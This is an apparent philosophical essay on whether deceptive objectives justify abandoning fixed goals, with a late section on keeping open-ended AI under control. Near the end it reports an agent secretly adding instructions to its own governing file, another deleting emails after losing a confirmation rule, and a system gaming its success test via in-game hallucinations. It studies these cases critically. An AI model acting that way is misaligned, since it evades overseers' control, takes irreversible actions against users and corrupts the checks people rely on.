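The standard example is happiness. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick described a "fundamental paradox of Hedonism", in which people who desire pleasure too strongly get less of it. He thought this applied to active pleasures but hardly to simple bodily ones. A hunter who keeps thinking about his own enjoyment never gets caught up in the chase, and a scholar enjoys study fully only when curiosity makes him forget himself.

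John Stuart Mill reached a similar view after a breakdown in his youth. In his *Autobiography* (1873), he says he never stopped believing that happiness was the test of conduct and the purpose of life, but came to think that "this end was only to be attained by not making it the direct end". Happiness was still his final goal and his success test, but he no longer used it as his search signal.

Derek Parfit generalized the idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He calls a theory indirectly self-defeating if people who try to achieve the aims it gives them achieve those aims less well. One of his examples is Kate, a writer who wants above all to make her books as good as possible. She works until she is exhausted and depressed, but if she cared mainly about her own happiness, her work would bore her and her life would go worse. So even if the right aim for Kate is that her life should go well,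 she shouldn't always put that aim first.

Parfit doesn't think this refutes the theory, which is about what makes Kate's life better and can be true even if she does best by rarely thinking about it. The fault would be more serious if people *succeeded* in following the theory and achieved its aims less well as a result. Parfit calls such a theory directly self-defeating.

Peter Railton made the same distinction between a standard of success and a way of deciding in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). His example is a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. A coach advises him to devote himself to the play and think less about the result. He does so, comes to enjoy tennis for its own sake, and wins more. Railton adds that the player would have dropped the new approach if it hadn't improved his game, so he still judges the approach by whether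 it helps him win, even though he no longer uses winning to guide his strokes.

Jon Elster's examples in *Sour Grapes* (1983) are harder to deal with. He describes states that are essentially by-products, which people can't bring about by aiming at them because the attempt gets in the way. Trying hard to fall asleep keeps a person awake, and trying to be spontaneous makes a person stiff. Elster allows that indirect methods sometimes work. An insomniac can take a pill or read a dull book.

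Elster's cases differ from the mazes. Insomniacs know what sleep is and whether they are getting closer to it, but wanting it and checking for it make it harder to fall asleep. In the hard maze, the score misled the search, but the experimenters' wishes didn't affect the robots, and they could test every robot for success without disturbing it. Deception is therefore a weaker reason to drop a goal than insomnia is, because a search with a misleading score can keep its success test without harm.

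### When an agent has to forget its goal

Distinguishing between keeping a goal and following it doesn't help an agent that can't keep the goal without following it. Elster discusses people who decide to believe in God because the belief would be useful to them. To believe sincerely, they must forget that this was why they started. In a milder case, a scientist who asks every morning whether today's work will cure the disease may find it hard to follow up on an odd result, even after deciding to ignore the answer.

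Forgetting the goal also has a drawback, because someone who has forgotten it can't notice when the method stops serving it. A rough calculation can compare this with the drawback of remembering. Suppose an indirect method reaches the goal with probability p while it stays suitable, but has probability q of becoming unsuitable. Someone who remembers the goal will notice and switch to an equally good method in time, but remembering also distracts them, which lowers their chance of success by c.

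chance of success if the agent forgets = (1 − q)p

chance of success if the agent remembers = p − c

Remembering is better if c is less than qp. With p = 30%, q = 20% and c = 3 percentage points, the agent succeeds 27% of the time by remembering and 24% by forgetting. If distraction lowers the success rate by 10 points instead, remembering works only 20% of the time, so forgetting is better. For the maze robots c is zero, for the insomniac it may be almost as large as p, and for a laboratory it is somewhere in between.

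When pursuing a goal makes it harder to reach, it is often best for someone else to keep track of it. A doctor can record whether a patient sleeps so that the patient doesn't have to, and a research director can think about the cure while the chemists follow their curiosity. The laboratory then keeps its goal even though the chemists rarely think about it.

If nobody can play that part, a person with a fixed goal may have good reason to give it up. Parfit accepts this possibility and calls a theory self-effacing if it implies that people should stop believing it. Of the philosophical parallels, this comes closest to the strong conclusion. But the only reason to give up the goal is that doing so serves it, so someone who never had the goal has no such reason. The parallel also depends on distraction, which the argument from deception does not involve.

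### Would novelty seekers outcompete agents with stable goals?

Many writers on AI expect agents with very different final goals to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in existence, acquiring resources and protecting their goals from change. On the forum LessWrong, Ivan Vendrov asked whether this expectation is "just plain false". He suggested that if Lehman and Stanley are right, coherent agents that keep their goals stable will reliably lose to incoherent processes that search for novelty.

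"Coherent" here has a technical meaning, which comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on choices between gambles in the 1940s. An agent is coherent in their sense if its preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness.** Of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Continuity.** If B is between A and C in its preferences, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
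- **Independence.** If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B when everything else is equal.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that we can then assign each outcome x a number u(x), its utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

expected utility = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability of outcome x₁, and so on. None of the conditions concerns change over time, so coherence alone doesn't require a stable goal. Vendrov's question combines the two, but an agent could have one without the other.

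The first reply was that an agent can seek novelty and be perfectly coherent. Suppose a searcher gets one point for each room it enters for the first time. Visiting rooms A, B and C is worth three points, and visiting A twice and then B is worth two. The searcher's preference for the next room keeps changing, because a room earns no points after the first visit, but its ranking of whole journeys stays the same. The commenter added that agents with other goals would also seek novelty, because learning usually gives them more power to reach those goals.

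This reply is correct but weaker than it may appear. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* shows that any agent can be described as a maximiser of expected utility by assigning, for each possible history, 1 point to the action the agent would take and 0 to every other action. The agent then scores as highly as possible, even if it acts at random or twitches forever. Vendrov similarly complained that the theory has enough free parameters to redescribe almost any successful algorithm after the fact. So we can't tell from coherence in this thin sense whether an agent has a fixed final goal. To say that it has one, we have to be able to state the goal without listing everything the agent does.

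The commenter's other point was that Lehman and Stanley's experiments used searches that can't plan, and so can't accept a worse score now for a better one later. Bayesian optimisation, by contrast, estimates how good each untested candidate is and how uncertain that estimate is. One common rule tests the candidate with the highest value of:

priority = expected score + κ × uncertainty

κ sets how much weight the search gives to exploration. With κ = 1, a candidate with an expected score of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.4 has a priority of 0.7. It ranks above a safe candidate with an expected score of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.05, whose priority is 0.65, much as the laboratory with two compounds had reason to test the worse prospect.

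Vendrov agreed that the experiments didn't cover searches that plan, but doubted that evolution with limited computing power would produce explicit planners. His opponent didn't claim that it would, and thought the answer depended on the task. Training on image recognition, for example, probably wouldn't produce a long-term planner. Vendrov also pointed out that even unlimited computing power wouldn't remove the need for experiments, because computing power doesn't supply facts about the world. That seems right, and it limits how much planning can help with a distant discovery, because a planner with poor estimates can be misled just as a simple search can.

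### Using a better method or dissolving into it

Another, more general reply in the exchange was that if somebody could prove that incoherent searches beat coherent ones, a coherent agent would accept the proof and "harness" an incoherent search. For example, a laboratory that wants a cure would set up a novelty search and use what it found. On this view, learning that novelty search works better could be a reason to change the method but never to abandon the goal.

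Vendrov answered that the argument depended heavily on the word "harness." If the incoherent processes really are superior, agents that keep a goal won't last in competition with them, and in the long run those agents would be "dissolving into" the process they adopted.

Some arithmetic shows how this could happen. Imagine two kinds of system that copy themselves in proportion to what they discover. One only searches for novelty. The other runs the same search but spends 1% of its resources on checking the results against a final goal, so it makes 1% fewer copies in each round. If the two kinds start out equally common, then after 500 rounds the ratio between them is:

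0.99^500 ≈ 0.0066

Fewer than one system in 100 would still have the goal. No single system needs to change its mind for this to happen.

The outcome depends on three assumptions that the maze experiments don't test: discoveries lead to more copies of the systems that make them, the check is a net disadvantage, and nothing else protects systems that have goals. A check could easily more than make up for its burden by stopping useless lines of research, such as the trivial variations that novelty search can keep producing in a maze. More importantly, the arithmetic predicts which systems become common, not which ones make better discoveries by any standard other than their own spread, so a laboratory that closed after curing the disease it studied would count as a failure.

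Vendrov supported his doubts about coherence with biology. He said the conditions for coherence are equivalent to perfect resistance to a Dutch book, a set of bets that someone accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. Successful organisms from bacteria to humans lack this resistance, so he wouldn't use much limited computing power to achieve it. *There are no coherence theorems* corrects part of this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has nothing to do with exploitation, and the separate arguments that incoherent agents lose money need further assumptions, such as how the agent responds to a series of offers. Even with this correction, creatures can evidently flourish without perfect coherence, but it doesn't follow that they would flourish less with stable aims.

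Another commenter made that separation explicit, saying that competent creatures commonly want to survive, become smarter and have resources, whether or not their preferences ever become coherent. The commenter also doubted that a mind whose world grows along with it must be heading in any one direction. Humanity has many serious projects now and may later have others that nobody can yet imagine. Intelligence might therefore have no fixed final goal, but the commenter's reason was the growth of options, not deceptive objectives.

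### Can a broad aim mislead too?

Vendrov ended with a harder question. If an agent uses its goal to choose among search methods, could it do better still by searching for novelty among novelty-seeking methods? This applies the original argument one level up, and it applies to the middle conclusion as well. If the goal "cure this disease" can mislead a search, the goal "make discoveries" might also mislead a search for search methods.

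It can, once somebody has to estimate which method will produce more. Suppose a laboratory wants as many discoveries as possible in ten years and is comparing two methods:

| Method | Discoveries after 3 years | Discoveries after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady: 3 a year | 9 | 30 |
| Slow start: none for 5 years, then 10 a year | 0 | 50 |

A director who compares results after three years will choose the steady method and lose 20 discoveries. The mistake comes from using an early count to predict the final one, not from the broad aim, which correctly ranks the slow method higher once the ten years are over. Distance to the exit was a similarly bad predictor of which robots would lead to a solution.

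The remedy is much the same as before. If the director splits the budget evenly and each method's output halves, the laboratory makes 15 discoveries with one method and 25 with the other, or 40 in all. That is worse than funding only the better method, but better than trusting the early count. The director still has to decide how many methods to keep and for how long, and could get that wrong too. Estimates at every level can be wrong, so at some point the director has to settle for a rule of thumb.

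A searcher without a final goal faces the same regress, because it also has to choose which method to spend its time on. Vendrov's phrase "does better" also requires some measure of results.

A final goal must sometimes guide choices as well as serve to judge finished results, because a goal that never affected any choice would hardly be a goal. Railton's tennis player counts as wanting to win because he would change his approach if he kept losing. A laboratory that kept using the same method whatever happened to its patients would have cures as a goal in name only. But a final goal can mislead wherever it guides a choice, and the narrow conclusion is sound only if it allows for this. That conclusion is that the goal should be kept out of choices where its estimates are poor, which in a deceptive problem means most of the small steps.

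Broad aims can also go wrong because people formulate them badly. A laboratory that measures success by counting discoveries may publish many trivial ones. The problem is then a bad test of success, not a mistaken estimate, because trivial discoveries do raise the count. The laboratory should change the test to reflect what it cared about all along.

### Does "find what is interesting" stay the same?

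Stanley and Lehman prefer interestingness as a guide, and people's judgements of what is interesting change over time. Whether "find what is interesting" is a fixed goal therefore depends on whose judgements the phrase refers to, and from what time.

Let I₀(x) be how interesting a searcher finds x at the start, and Iₜ(x) how interesting the same searcher finds it at time t. If xₜ is what the search finds at time t, the phrase could mean maximising either of these totals:

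by the first standard: I₀(x₁) + I₀(x₂) + I₀(x₃) + …

by the standard of the time: I₁(x₁) + I₂(x₂) + I₃(x₃) + …

The first is fixed in every sense. A Picbreeder user who followed it would keep looking for whatever appealed to them on the first day. The second keeps the same rule but lets its content change, as a person can always obey the current law even when the law changes. OMNI is closer to the first if the AI model that judges interest never changes.

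The second reading fits Stanley and Lehman's view of discovery better, since new finds teach people to see value in things they would once have ignored. But searchers who can influence their own tastes could raise the total without discovering anything, by becoming easily impressed.

Most people would call that a corruption of interest. To say so, they need some idea of what makes a change of taste good. They might approve of changes that come from wider experience or better understanding, and reject those that come from boredom or drugs. That idea may be vague, but it serves as a broader standard for assessing the changing judgements. If that standard stays the same, the searcher has a fixed goal of the kind the middle conclusion recommends.

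A searcher has a fixed goal in a sense that matters only if it has a standard that could reject some changes to its tastes. Without this requirement, every searcher would qualify. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* shows that any agent can be given a utility function, and we could similarly write down a rule for any series of tastes, however chaotic, and call it a fixed goal. But if a searcher would accept any change, we also lose any reason to expect its later tastes to be better than its earlier ones.

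A searcher could have reasons for each change without having one permanent final goal. It could judge each change by its other standards and later revise those too. Every standard would be open to revision, but never all at once. Scientists treat their theories and instruments somewhat like this. The strong conclusion is therefore coherent, but it needs an argument for preferring this arrangement, and deceptive objectives don't provide one.

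### Simon and Deutsch on revising final goals

Several arguments for revising final goals don't depend on deception. Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, gives one in later editions of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, in a discussion of designing without final goals. His example is a painter in oils. Each patch of paint changes the pattern on the canvas, and the new pattern suggests new aims to the painter. Simon thinks city planning works similarly, because nobody can foresee the distant effects of a plan, and the people who live with the results will have wishes of their own. In his view, what planners call final goals are standards for choosing the conditions they leave to their successors.

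Simon also anticipated part of Stanley and Lehman's case. He thought people could search with only a general sense of novelty or interest to guide them, and that scientific discovery worked this way. But he left ends open because he thought experience changes what people want. His argument also requires that the later wishes deserve to count, either because experience has improved them or because the later people have a right to decide for themselves. The argument is plausible for planning a city but less so for curing a disease, since the next generation of patients will presumably still want to be cured.

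Even Simon recommends that planners leave their successors many options, few irreversible commitments, more knowledge and a greater capacity for experience. These aims could stay the same for centuries while particular plans changed, so his advice fits the middle conclusion better than the strong one.

The physicist David Deutsch goes further, arguing in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that all knowledge grows by guessing and criticism, including knowledge of what is worth wanting. His essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) applies this to AI and argues that a mind with general creativity must be able to question any aim its makers give it. A system that can't do so may be very good at meeting a set criterion, but in his view it isn't thinking as people do.

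Deutsch needs two further premises. The first is that aims can be mistaken, so criticism can bring a person closer to better ones. Someone who thinks final goals are just facts about what a person happens to want will see revising them as a change, not a correction. The second premise, that an aim closed to criticism cripples creativity in general, is doubtful. A mathematician may spend a lifetime on one conjecture, never question whether it is worth proving, and still invent new methods. Deutsch could reply that the mathematician was *able* to question it, and that this ability makes the difference. This is hard to test with people, because nobody can remove the ability without affecting the rest of the mind.

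The duty not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes does look permanent in Deutsch's view. He suggests it may be the basis of all morality. If so, even a mind that questioned everything would have a reason to preserve its ability to question.

### The claim that fixed purposes run out

The most recent argument comes from Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, who say an open-ended intelligence must be able to transform its own purposes. They offer this part of their work as the rationale for a design, not as a complete theory. It starts from the idea that a purpose determines which signals count as relevant. If D is the set of relevant signals and E is the part the system has experienced, let P(E) be the best performance it can reach with that experience. They assume that more experience never lowers P, and that P has an upper bound. The best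 possible performance is then:

ceiling = the least upper bound of P(E), over all E within D

As experience grows, performance never falls and eventually levels off. Hegelich and colleagues call the purpose saturated once performance is within a small distance ε of the ceiling. The system may then adopt a new purpose that makes previously ignored signals relevant. The researchers illustrate the need for new purposes with monkeys that can physically make fire by striking or rubbing things together but can't see any value in doing so.

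The mathematics does not fully support the conclusion. Hegelich and colleagues say that every growing stream of experience gets within ε of the ceiling in a finite number of steps. That holds if the stream eventually covers everything important in D, but a stream can keep growing without doing so. For example, a robot could explore one endless corridor while the exit was down another. Its performance would level off far below the ceiling, and it should then change its search rather than its purpose. A system may be unable to tell whether progress has stopped because the objective is deceptive or because the search is finished, so if it changed its purpose whenever progress stopped, it might abandon a goal it could still reach.

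The assumption of an upper bound matters too. Suppose the purpose is to make discoveries, and k discoveries earn a score of k/(k + 1). The score can never exceed 1, and after 100 discoveries it is within 0.01 of 1. But the next discovery may be worth as much as the first, and discoveries need not run out. The purpose looks saturated only because of the scale, since a plain count of discoveries would have no upper bound.

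A system can also keep its purpose while changing what it considers relevant. A laboratory might learn that gut bacteria affect the disease it studies and start collecting data it used to throw away. Hegelich and colleagues allow that a ceiling can rise without a change of purpose if the system stops rejecting certain signals for other reasons. But in their model, the relevance of a signal to a given purpose is settled from the start. What they call a purpose is therefore often closer to an intermediate target, and an argument for replacing intermediate targets supports the narrow conclusion.

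They see a similar limit in their own first proposal. A system that builds new purposes only by combining a finite stock of old ones will run out. With 20 possible signals, for example, there are 2^20 (about a million) sets of relevant signals, but a system that has to add at least one new signal each time can expand its territory at most 20 times. To avoid this, they let the system extend its language, relying on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem as strengthened by J. Barkley Rosser. The theorem implies that any consistent formal system that has axioms a computer could list and includes enough arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. A larger system can settle some of these, but has undecidable statements of its own.

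This is a good reason to think that inquiry need never end. But settling more questions about numbers, like understanding nature, is a fixed goal that nobody can complete. A mathematician could keep that goal while moving to ever stronger systems.

Hegelich and colleagues' design includes something similar, an "a priori meta-telos", which is a built-in instruction to construct new purposes whenever the existing ones are exhausted. They want the system to be able to revise all its goals, but if it removed this instruction, nothing in the design would make it continue. If the instruction is permanent, the system has a broad fixed goal.

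To argue for changing purposes at every level, Hegelich and colleagues would also need a premise about which new purposes are better. They contrast their design with Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that may change even its own goal, but only after proving the change is an improvement by the old goal's standard. They drop that requirement. A new framework must still be able to represent the old one's reasoning and must settle at least one question the old one couldn't. Yet a system could meet both conditions and adopt a pointless or cruel purpose. They therefore have to assume that being able to express and decide more is itself an improvement, or add some other standard for choosing between purposes.

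## What follows for keeping innovation-seeking AI under control?

A fixed goal helps people control an AI system because they can write it down in advance and check the results against it. Developers would lose that check if deceptive objectives forced them to give up fixed goals. How much they would lose depends on which of the three conclusions they accept. Suppose a developer builds an AI system to run the laboratory's search for a cure.

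Under the narrow conclusion, the system can study whatever compounds look odd or promising, while people keep the goal of curing the disease and run the clinical trial. The developer can't predict which compounds the system will study, but still decides what counts as a cure. This works only if the system can't alter the trial or its results.

Under the middle conclusion, the developer might ask for anything valuable to medicine. Control then depends on how well the developer specifies that aim. A strong painkiller that causes addiction is valuable by some descriptions and harmful by others. The trial is also hard to design beforehand, since nobody knows what the system will find.

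If the strong conclusion holds, the standard of value can change too, so the developer has no fixed goal to specify or check. The developer could still limit what the system does, watch it and switch it off. If Vendrov is right that such systems would outcompete those with stable goals, the loss of control becomes more worrying.

### Open-ended systems can have fixed goals

Researchers call a system open-ended if it never stops producing new things. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue that any AI that outperforms people across a wide range of tasks must be open-ended. A model that learns only from fixed data will eventually stop surprising anyone who has learned the same data. To discover more, it would have to make guesses and test them.

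This may sound like support for the strong conclusion, but their definition concerns what an observer sees, not what the system is trying to do. A system is open-ended for an observer if its products are both novel and learnable. Let error(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products:

novel: for any T after t, there is a later T′ with error(t, T′) > error(t, T)

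learnable: error(t′, T) < error(t, T), whenever t < t′ < T

For example, someone who has seen 10 products might predict product 20 with an error of 2 and product 50 with an error of 9, so later products are harder to predict. If studying the first 40 products lowers the error for product 50 to 4, the observer is also learning. A television showing random static isn't open-ended, because the static stops being new once the observer knows the statistics of the noise.

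A system can meet this definition of open-endedness while always pursuing the same goal. One of Hughes and colleagues' main examples is AlphaGo, which kept finding strategies new to human experts although its goal was always to win at Go. They also require the observer to choose the measure of error before knowing anything about the system. So even the test for open-endedness needs a fixed standard, though the observer holds it rather than the system.

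Under the definition, if people can no longer understand what a system produces, it is no longer learnable for them, and so no longer open-ended. Hughes and colleagues treat this understanding as a minimum requirement for any open-ended system worth building. But they say nobody yet knows how to direct such a system towards an objective without making it less open-ended.

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same definition but then describes open-ended AI as having no fixed objective. It concludes that making such AI serve human values is a different problem from the usual one. The definition doesn't support the claim that open-ended AI has no fixed objective, since AlphaGo satisfies the definition and has one. FunSearch, one of the paper's own examples, evolves programs against an evaluator chosen in advance, as Bolouri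 and colleagues note. Even Habitats, where the rewards evolve, has a fixed survival rule that people can inspect.

Their warning is more convincing for systems whose standards really do change. They point out that a safety check made at one time may not hold later. If ε is the most expected harm that people will accept, a product at time t₁ can pass while a later one at t₂ fails:

expected harm at t₁ ≤ ε, but expected harm at t₂ > ε

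This can happen with a fixed goal too, because new products bring new risks. But then the developer at least still knows what the system is trying to achieve. In the 2026 version of their paper, Sheth and colleagues cite a report about an agent running on OpenClaw, a system for autonomous AI agents. The agent set up a nightly task that added instructions to the file governing its behaviour, and people noticed the change only two weeks later.

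### Steering a search indirectly

A developer who keeps the final goal but removes it from the search signal still gives up some control. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explain why by distinguishing three things. The ideal objective is what the experimenter wants, including that nobody gets hurt. The explicit incentives are what the search rewards. The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue, if the search produces agents that can learn.

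In ordinary optimisation, the experimenter translates the ideal objective fairly directly into explicit incentives, whereas in open-ended search the incentives are more like a guess about which conditions might eventually produce what the experimenter wants. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the experimenter in open-ended search to someone regulating an economy rather than designing a product.

A disadvantage of the narrow conclusion is that a signal with little information about the goal also has little information about what the search will try along the way. Novelty search rewards a new way of breaking a robot as readily as a new way of walking. A success test can reject the broken robot, but only after it has been damaged.

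Ecoffet and colleagues also give an argument that could support the strong conclusion. Biological evolution selects for survival and reproduction, yet people use contraception and care about justice, art and love. They think that nearly everything of moral worth comes from people having gone beyond what evolution selected for. It might therefore be good for AI agents to go beyond the incentives that produced them, especially since a powerful agent that could not abandon a slightly wrong goal could do enormous damage.

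An AI developer would be in evolution's position, not humanity's. People approve of having outgrown evolution's incentives because they judge the result by human values. An AI system that outgrew its own incentives might likewise approve of the result, but that wouldn't make the result good for people. Ecoffet and colleagues recognise that much depends on whether such agents would respect human beings. They suggest that this is more likely if there are objective moral truths that any good reasoner could find, but philosophers dispute whether such truths exist.

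Ecoffet and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether people can steer open-ended processes. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without solving the problem they were meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues also propose a more direct experiment, in which researchers run an open-ended search for a while, copy it, and continue the copies with different random choices. Broadly similar results would give developers some basis for predicting the search, but if the copies soon diverged, even a detailed record of one run would be a poor guide to the next.

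### Targets and constraints

Instead of a target that guides the search, such as "cure this disease", a developer can also hold a constraint fixed, such as "never give patients a compound that damages the heart". A constraint rules out some candidates but doesn't rank the rest, so it can't draw the search towards a local optimum in the way a misleading score does.

Lehman and Stanley (2010), in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*, added constraints of this kind to novelty search. They modelled these on the way that survival and reproduction constrain every organism. The rule can be written simply:

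reward = novelty, if the candidate meets the minimal criteria

reward = 0, otherwise

In two maze experiments, Lehman and Stanley found that this version solved the task more consistently than ordinary novelty search or fitness-based search. The criteria reduce the range of behaviours the search has to explore. In the maze with missing outer walls, for example, a rule that gave no reward for finishing outside the maze would stop robots from earning novelty in the empty space, without favouring any direction inside.

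In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) used no archive or behaviour description. They evolved mazes and robots together under a minimal criterion, and a single run produced many kinds of maze and robots that could solve them. A search can therefore be inventive under a fixed constraint.

A constraint can, however, remove the stepping stones. In the earlier example of the 20-bit trap function, the archive keeps one string for each number of 1s. If a rule bars any string that scores below 5, the archive can't keep strings with 15 to 19 ones, which score from 4 down to 0. The search gets as far as 14 ones and then has to flip the last six 0s at once.

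If the search could flip each bit independently with a probability of 1/20, its chance of making that jump in one attempt would be:

(1/20)⁶ × (19/20)¹⁴ ≈ 1 in 131 million

There are only about a million strings, so guessing at random would be faster. The rule doesn't favour any permitted string over another, but it makes the goal almost unreachable. A rule that barred only one of the strings with ten 1s would make hardly any difference, because many other routes would stay open.

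The first rule is so harmful partly because it sets a minimum for the misleading score itself. A safety constraint can be unrelated to that score, so it may block fewer of the routes that matter. But some safety constraints would still block many. For example, Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping a search within a set distance of behaviours already known to be safe, which would exclude most of the unfamiliar candidates that make an open-ended search worthwhile.

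Where the constraint applies also matters. A poisonous compound might be a stepping stone to a good drug. A rule against giving it to patients leaves it in the archive, where chemists can modify it, but a rule against studying it doesn't. If a candidate is dangerous only in use, the developer can let the system examine it in a simulation and apply the constraint before release. If finding it is itself dangerous, as with the design of a biological weapon, the constraint has to apply to the search, and the developer has to accept losing some stepping stones.

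Ecoffet and colleagues propose testing how well a search can work under this stricter kind of constraint. In one of their suggested benchmarks, novelty search must find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes the robot into a wall. This is hard because the search has to predict crashes, and predictions are least reliable for the most unfamiliar behaviours.

Sheth and colleagues argue that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two makes the third worse. Their example is OpenClaw, which reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its registry of add-on skills. This is a good example of safety falling behind, but it doesn't show that the lag was inevitable. The results with minimal criteria suggest that a well-chosen constraint can sometimes help a search,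 though success in a maze is only weak evidence about real-world safety.

A constraint must also stay in force. Sheth and colleagues describe another OpenClaw agent, whose user had told it to ask for confirmation before acting on an email inbox. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software condensed the contents and dropped that instruction. The agent began deleting emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. It was still pursuing its task, so having a stable goal didn't prevent the deletions. It would have been safer to enforce the confirmation step with software that didn't rely on the agent's memory and that the agent couldn't change.

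### A fixed test can still have loopholes

A fixed goal can still be a bad one, and the test for it can still be unreliable. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems behaving in ways that surprised their developers. In one case, a system playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations within the game so that it would appear to have succeeded. Leaving the test unchanged would have left that loophole open.

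Separating the search signal from the success test may help, because the system then has less incentive to look for loopholes in the test. But it can still come across them by accident, and this matters more for ambitious goals, because real successes are so rare. Suppose that out of every million candidates, one really achieves the goal and ten others pass the test by mistake. Even if the search ignores the test completely, the chance that the first candidate to pass is a false success is:

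10 ÷ (10 + 1) ≈ 91%

Now add an independent second test, which every real success passes but only one false success in a hundred does. That leaves an average of 0.1 false successes for each real one:

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 1) ≈ 9%

The improvement would be much smaller if both tests had the same loophole. For this reason, it seems sensible to combine well-scoped objectives with rigorous verification and human scientific judgement, as Dharna and colleagues recommend.

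Broad aims are harder to verify. If the test of a valuable discovery is whether people approve of it, a system could pass by persuading them. Sheth and colleagues also worry that people's preferences might gradually adapt to what AI systems produce. A system could then appear to serve human values better because those values had shifted toward what it produces.

For control, a test should be fixed in the sense that the system can't change it, but developers also need to be able to revise it when they find a loophole.

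### Does the argument count against a "Scientist AI"?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes making discoveries safely with a "Scientist AI", a system with no goals of its own. It would explain observations and estimate how likely different answers are, but wouldn't try to bring anything about. Each question would go to a fresh copy with no memory of earlier questions.

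This is different from the strong conclusion. There, a system has aims that can change, whereas a Scientist AI would have no aims for the world at all, and the people using it would keep theirs. Its training objective would also be fixed. The system would give each theory a weight that favours short theories and theories that fit the data:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

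There is no final goal here to which the stepping-stone argument could apply, but it does apply to the search for theories. Suppose theory A is 100 bits long and gives the data a probability of 2^(−50), while theory B is 120 bits long and gives them a probability of 2^(−40). A's weight is 1,024 times B's. But perhaps a small change to B would lead to theory C, which is 105 bits long and gives the data a probability of 2^(−20). C's weight would be about 34 million times A's.

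If A and B were the only theories the system knew, and it sampled them by weight, it would pick B, the stepping stone, about once in 1,025 draws. It would therefore neglect B, whereas steepest ascent would discard it. Bengio and colleagues recognise the problem and compare the search to a person with poor eyesight trying to find every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. They suggest giving the system all the theories that scientists have already proposed. This would keep it from overlooking those theories but wouldn't guarantee that it found a better one.

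A Scientist AI would also suggest experiments for people to carry out, favouring those that should reduce its uncertainty about which theory is right:

information gain = uncertainty before − expected uncertainty after

If two theories are equally likely, the uncertainty between them is 1 bit. An experiment yields the full bit if they confidently predict opposite results, and nothing if they predict the same result. Using this information gain as the signal avoids the usual kind of deception, because it doesn't measure closeness to a cure. But if both theories are wrong, an experiment on which they agree might reveal the error, and the signal gives no reason to run it. The people in charge could set aside some experiments for results that just look interesting. That would follow Stanley and Lehman's advice without giving the system any goal, including a changing one.

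A system without goals can still become part of one that has them. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could repeatedly ask the Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve a goal, and then carry out the answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a later formal argument for the design, acknowledges that its guarantees don't rule out such uses. Anyone who built an open-ended search around the Scientist AI would still have to decide what to keep fixed in it.

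Bengio and colleagues also want to use a Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks actions with too high a risk of harm. This constraint could also remove stepping stones. They recommend a stricter limit where the risk estimate is uncertain, which is sensible but makes unfamiliar ideas more likely to be blocked. Suppose the laboratory accepts an experiment only if the top of its estimated risk range is below 5%. A familiar experiment with an estimated risk of 2 to 4% would pass, while a new one with a range of 0 to 10% would fail, even if its most likely risk was only 1%. The laboratory could first run a small, contained version of the new experiment to narrow the range, if that version was safe enough to try.
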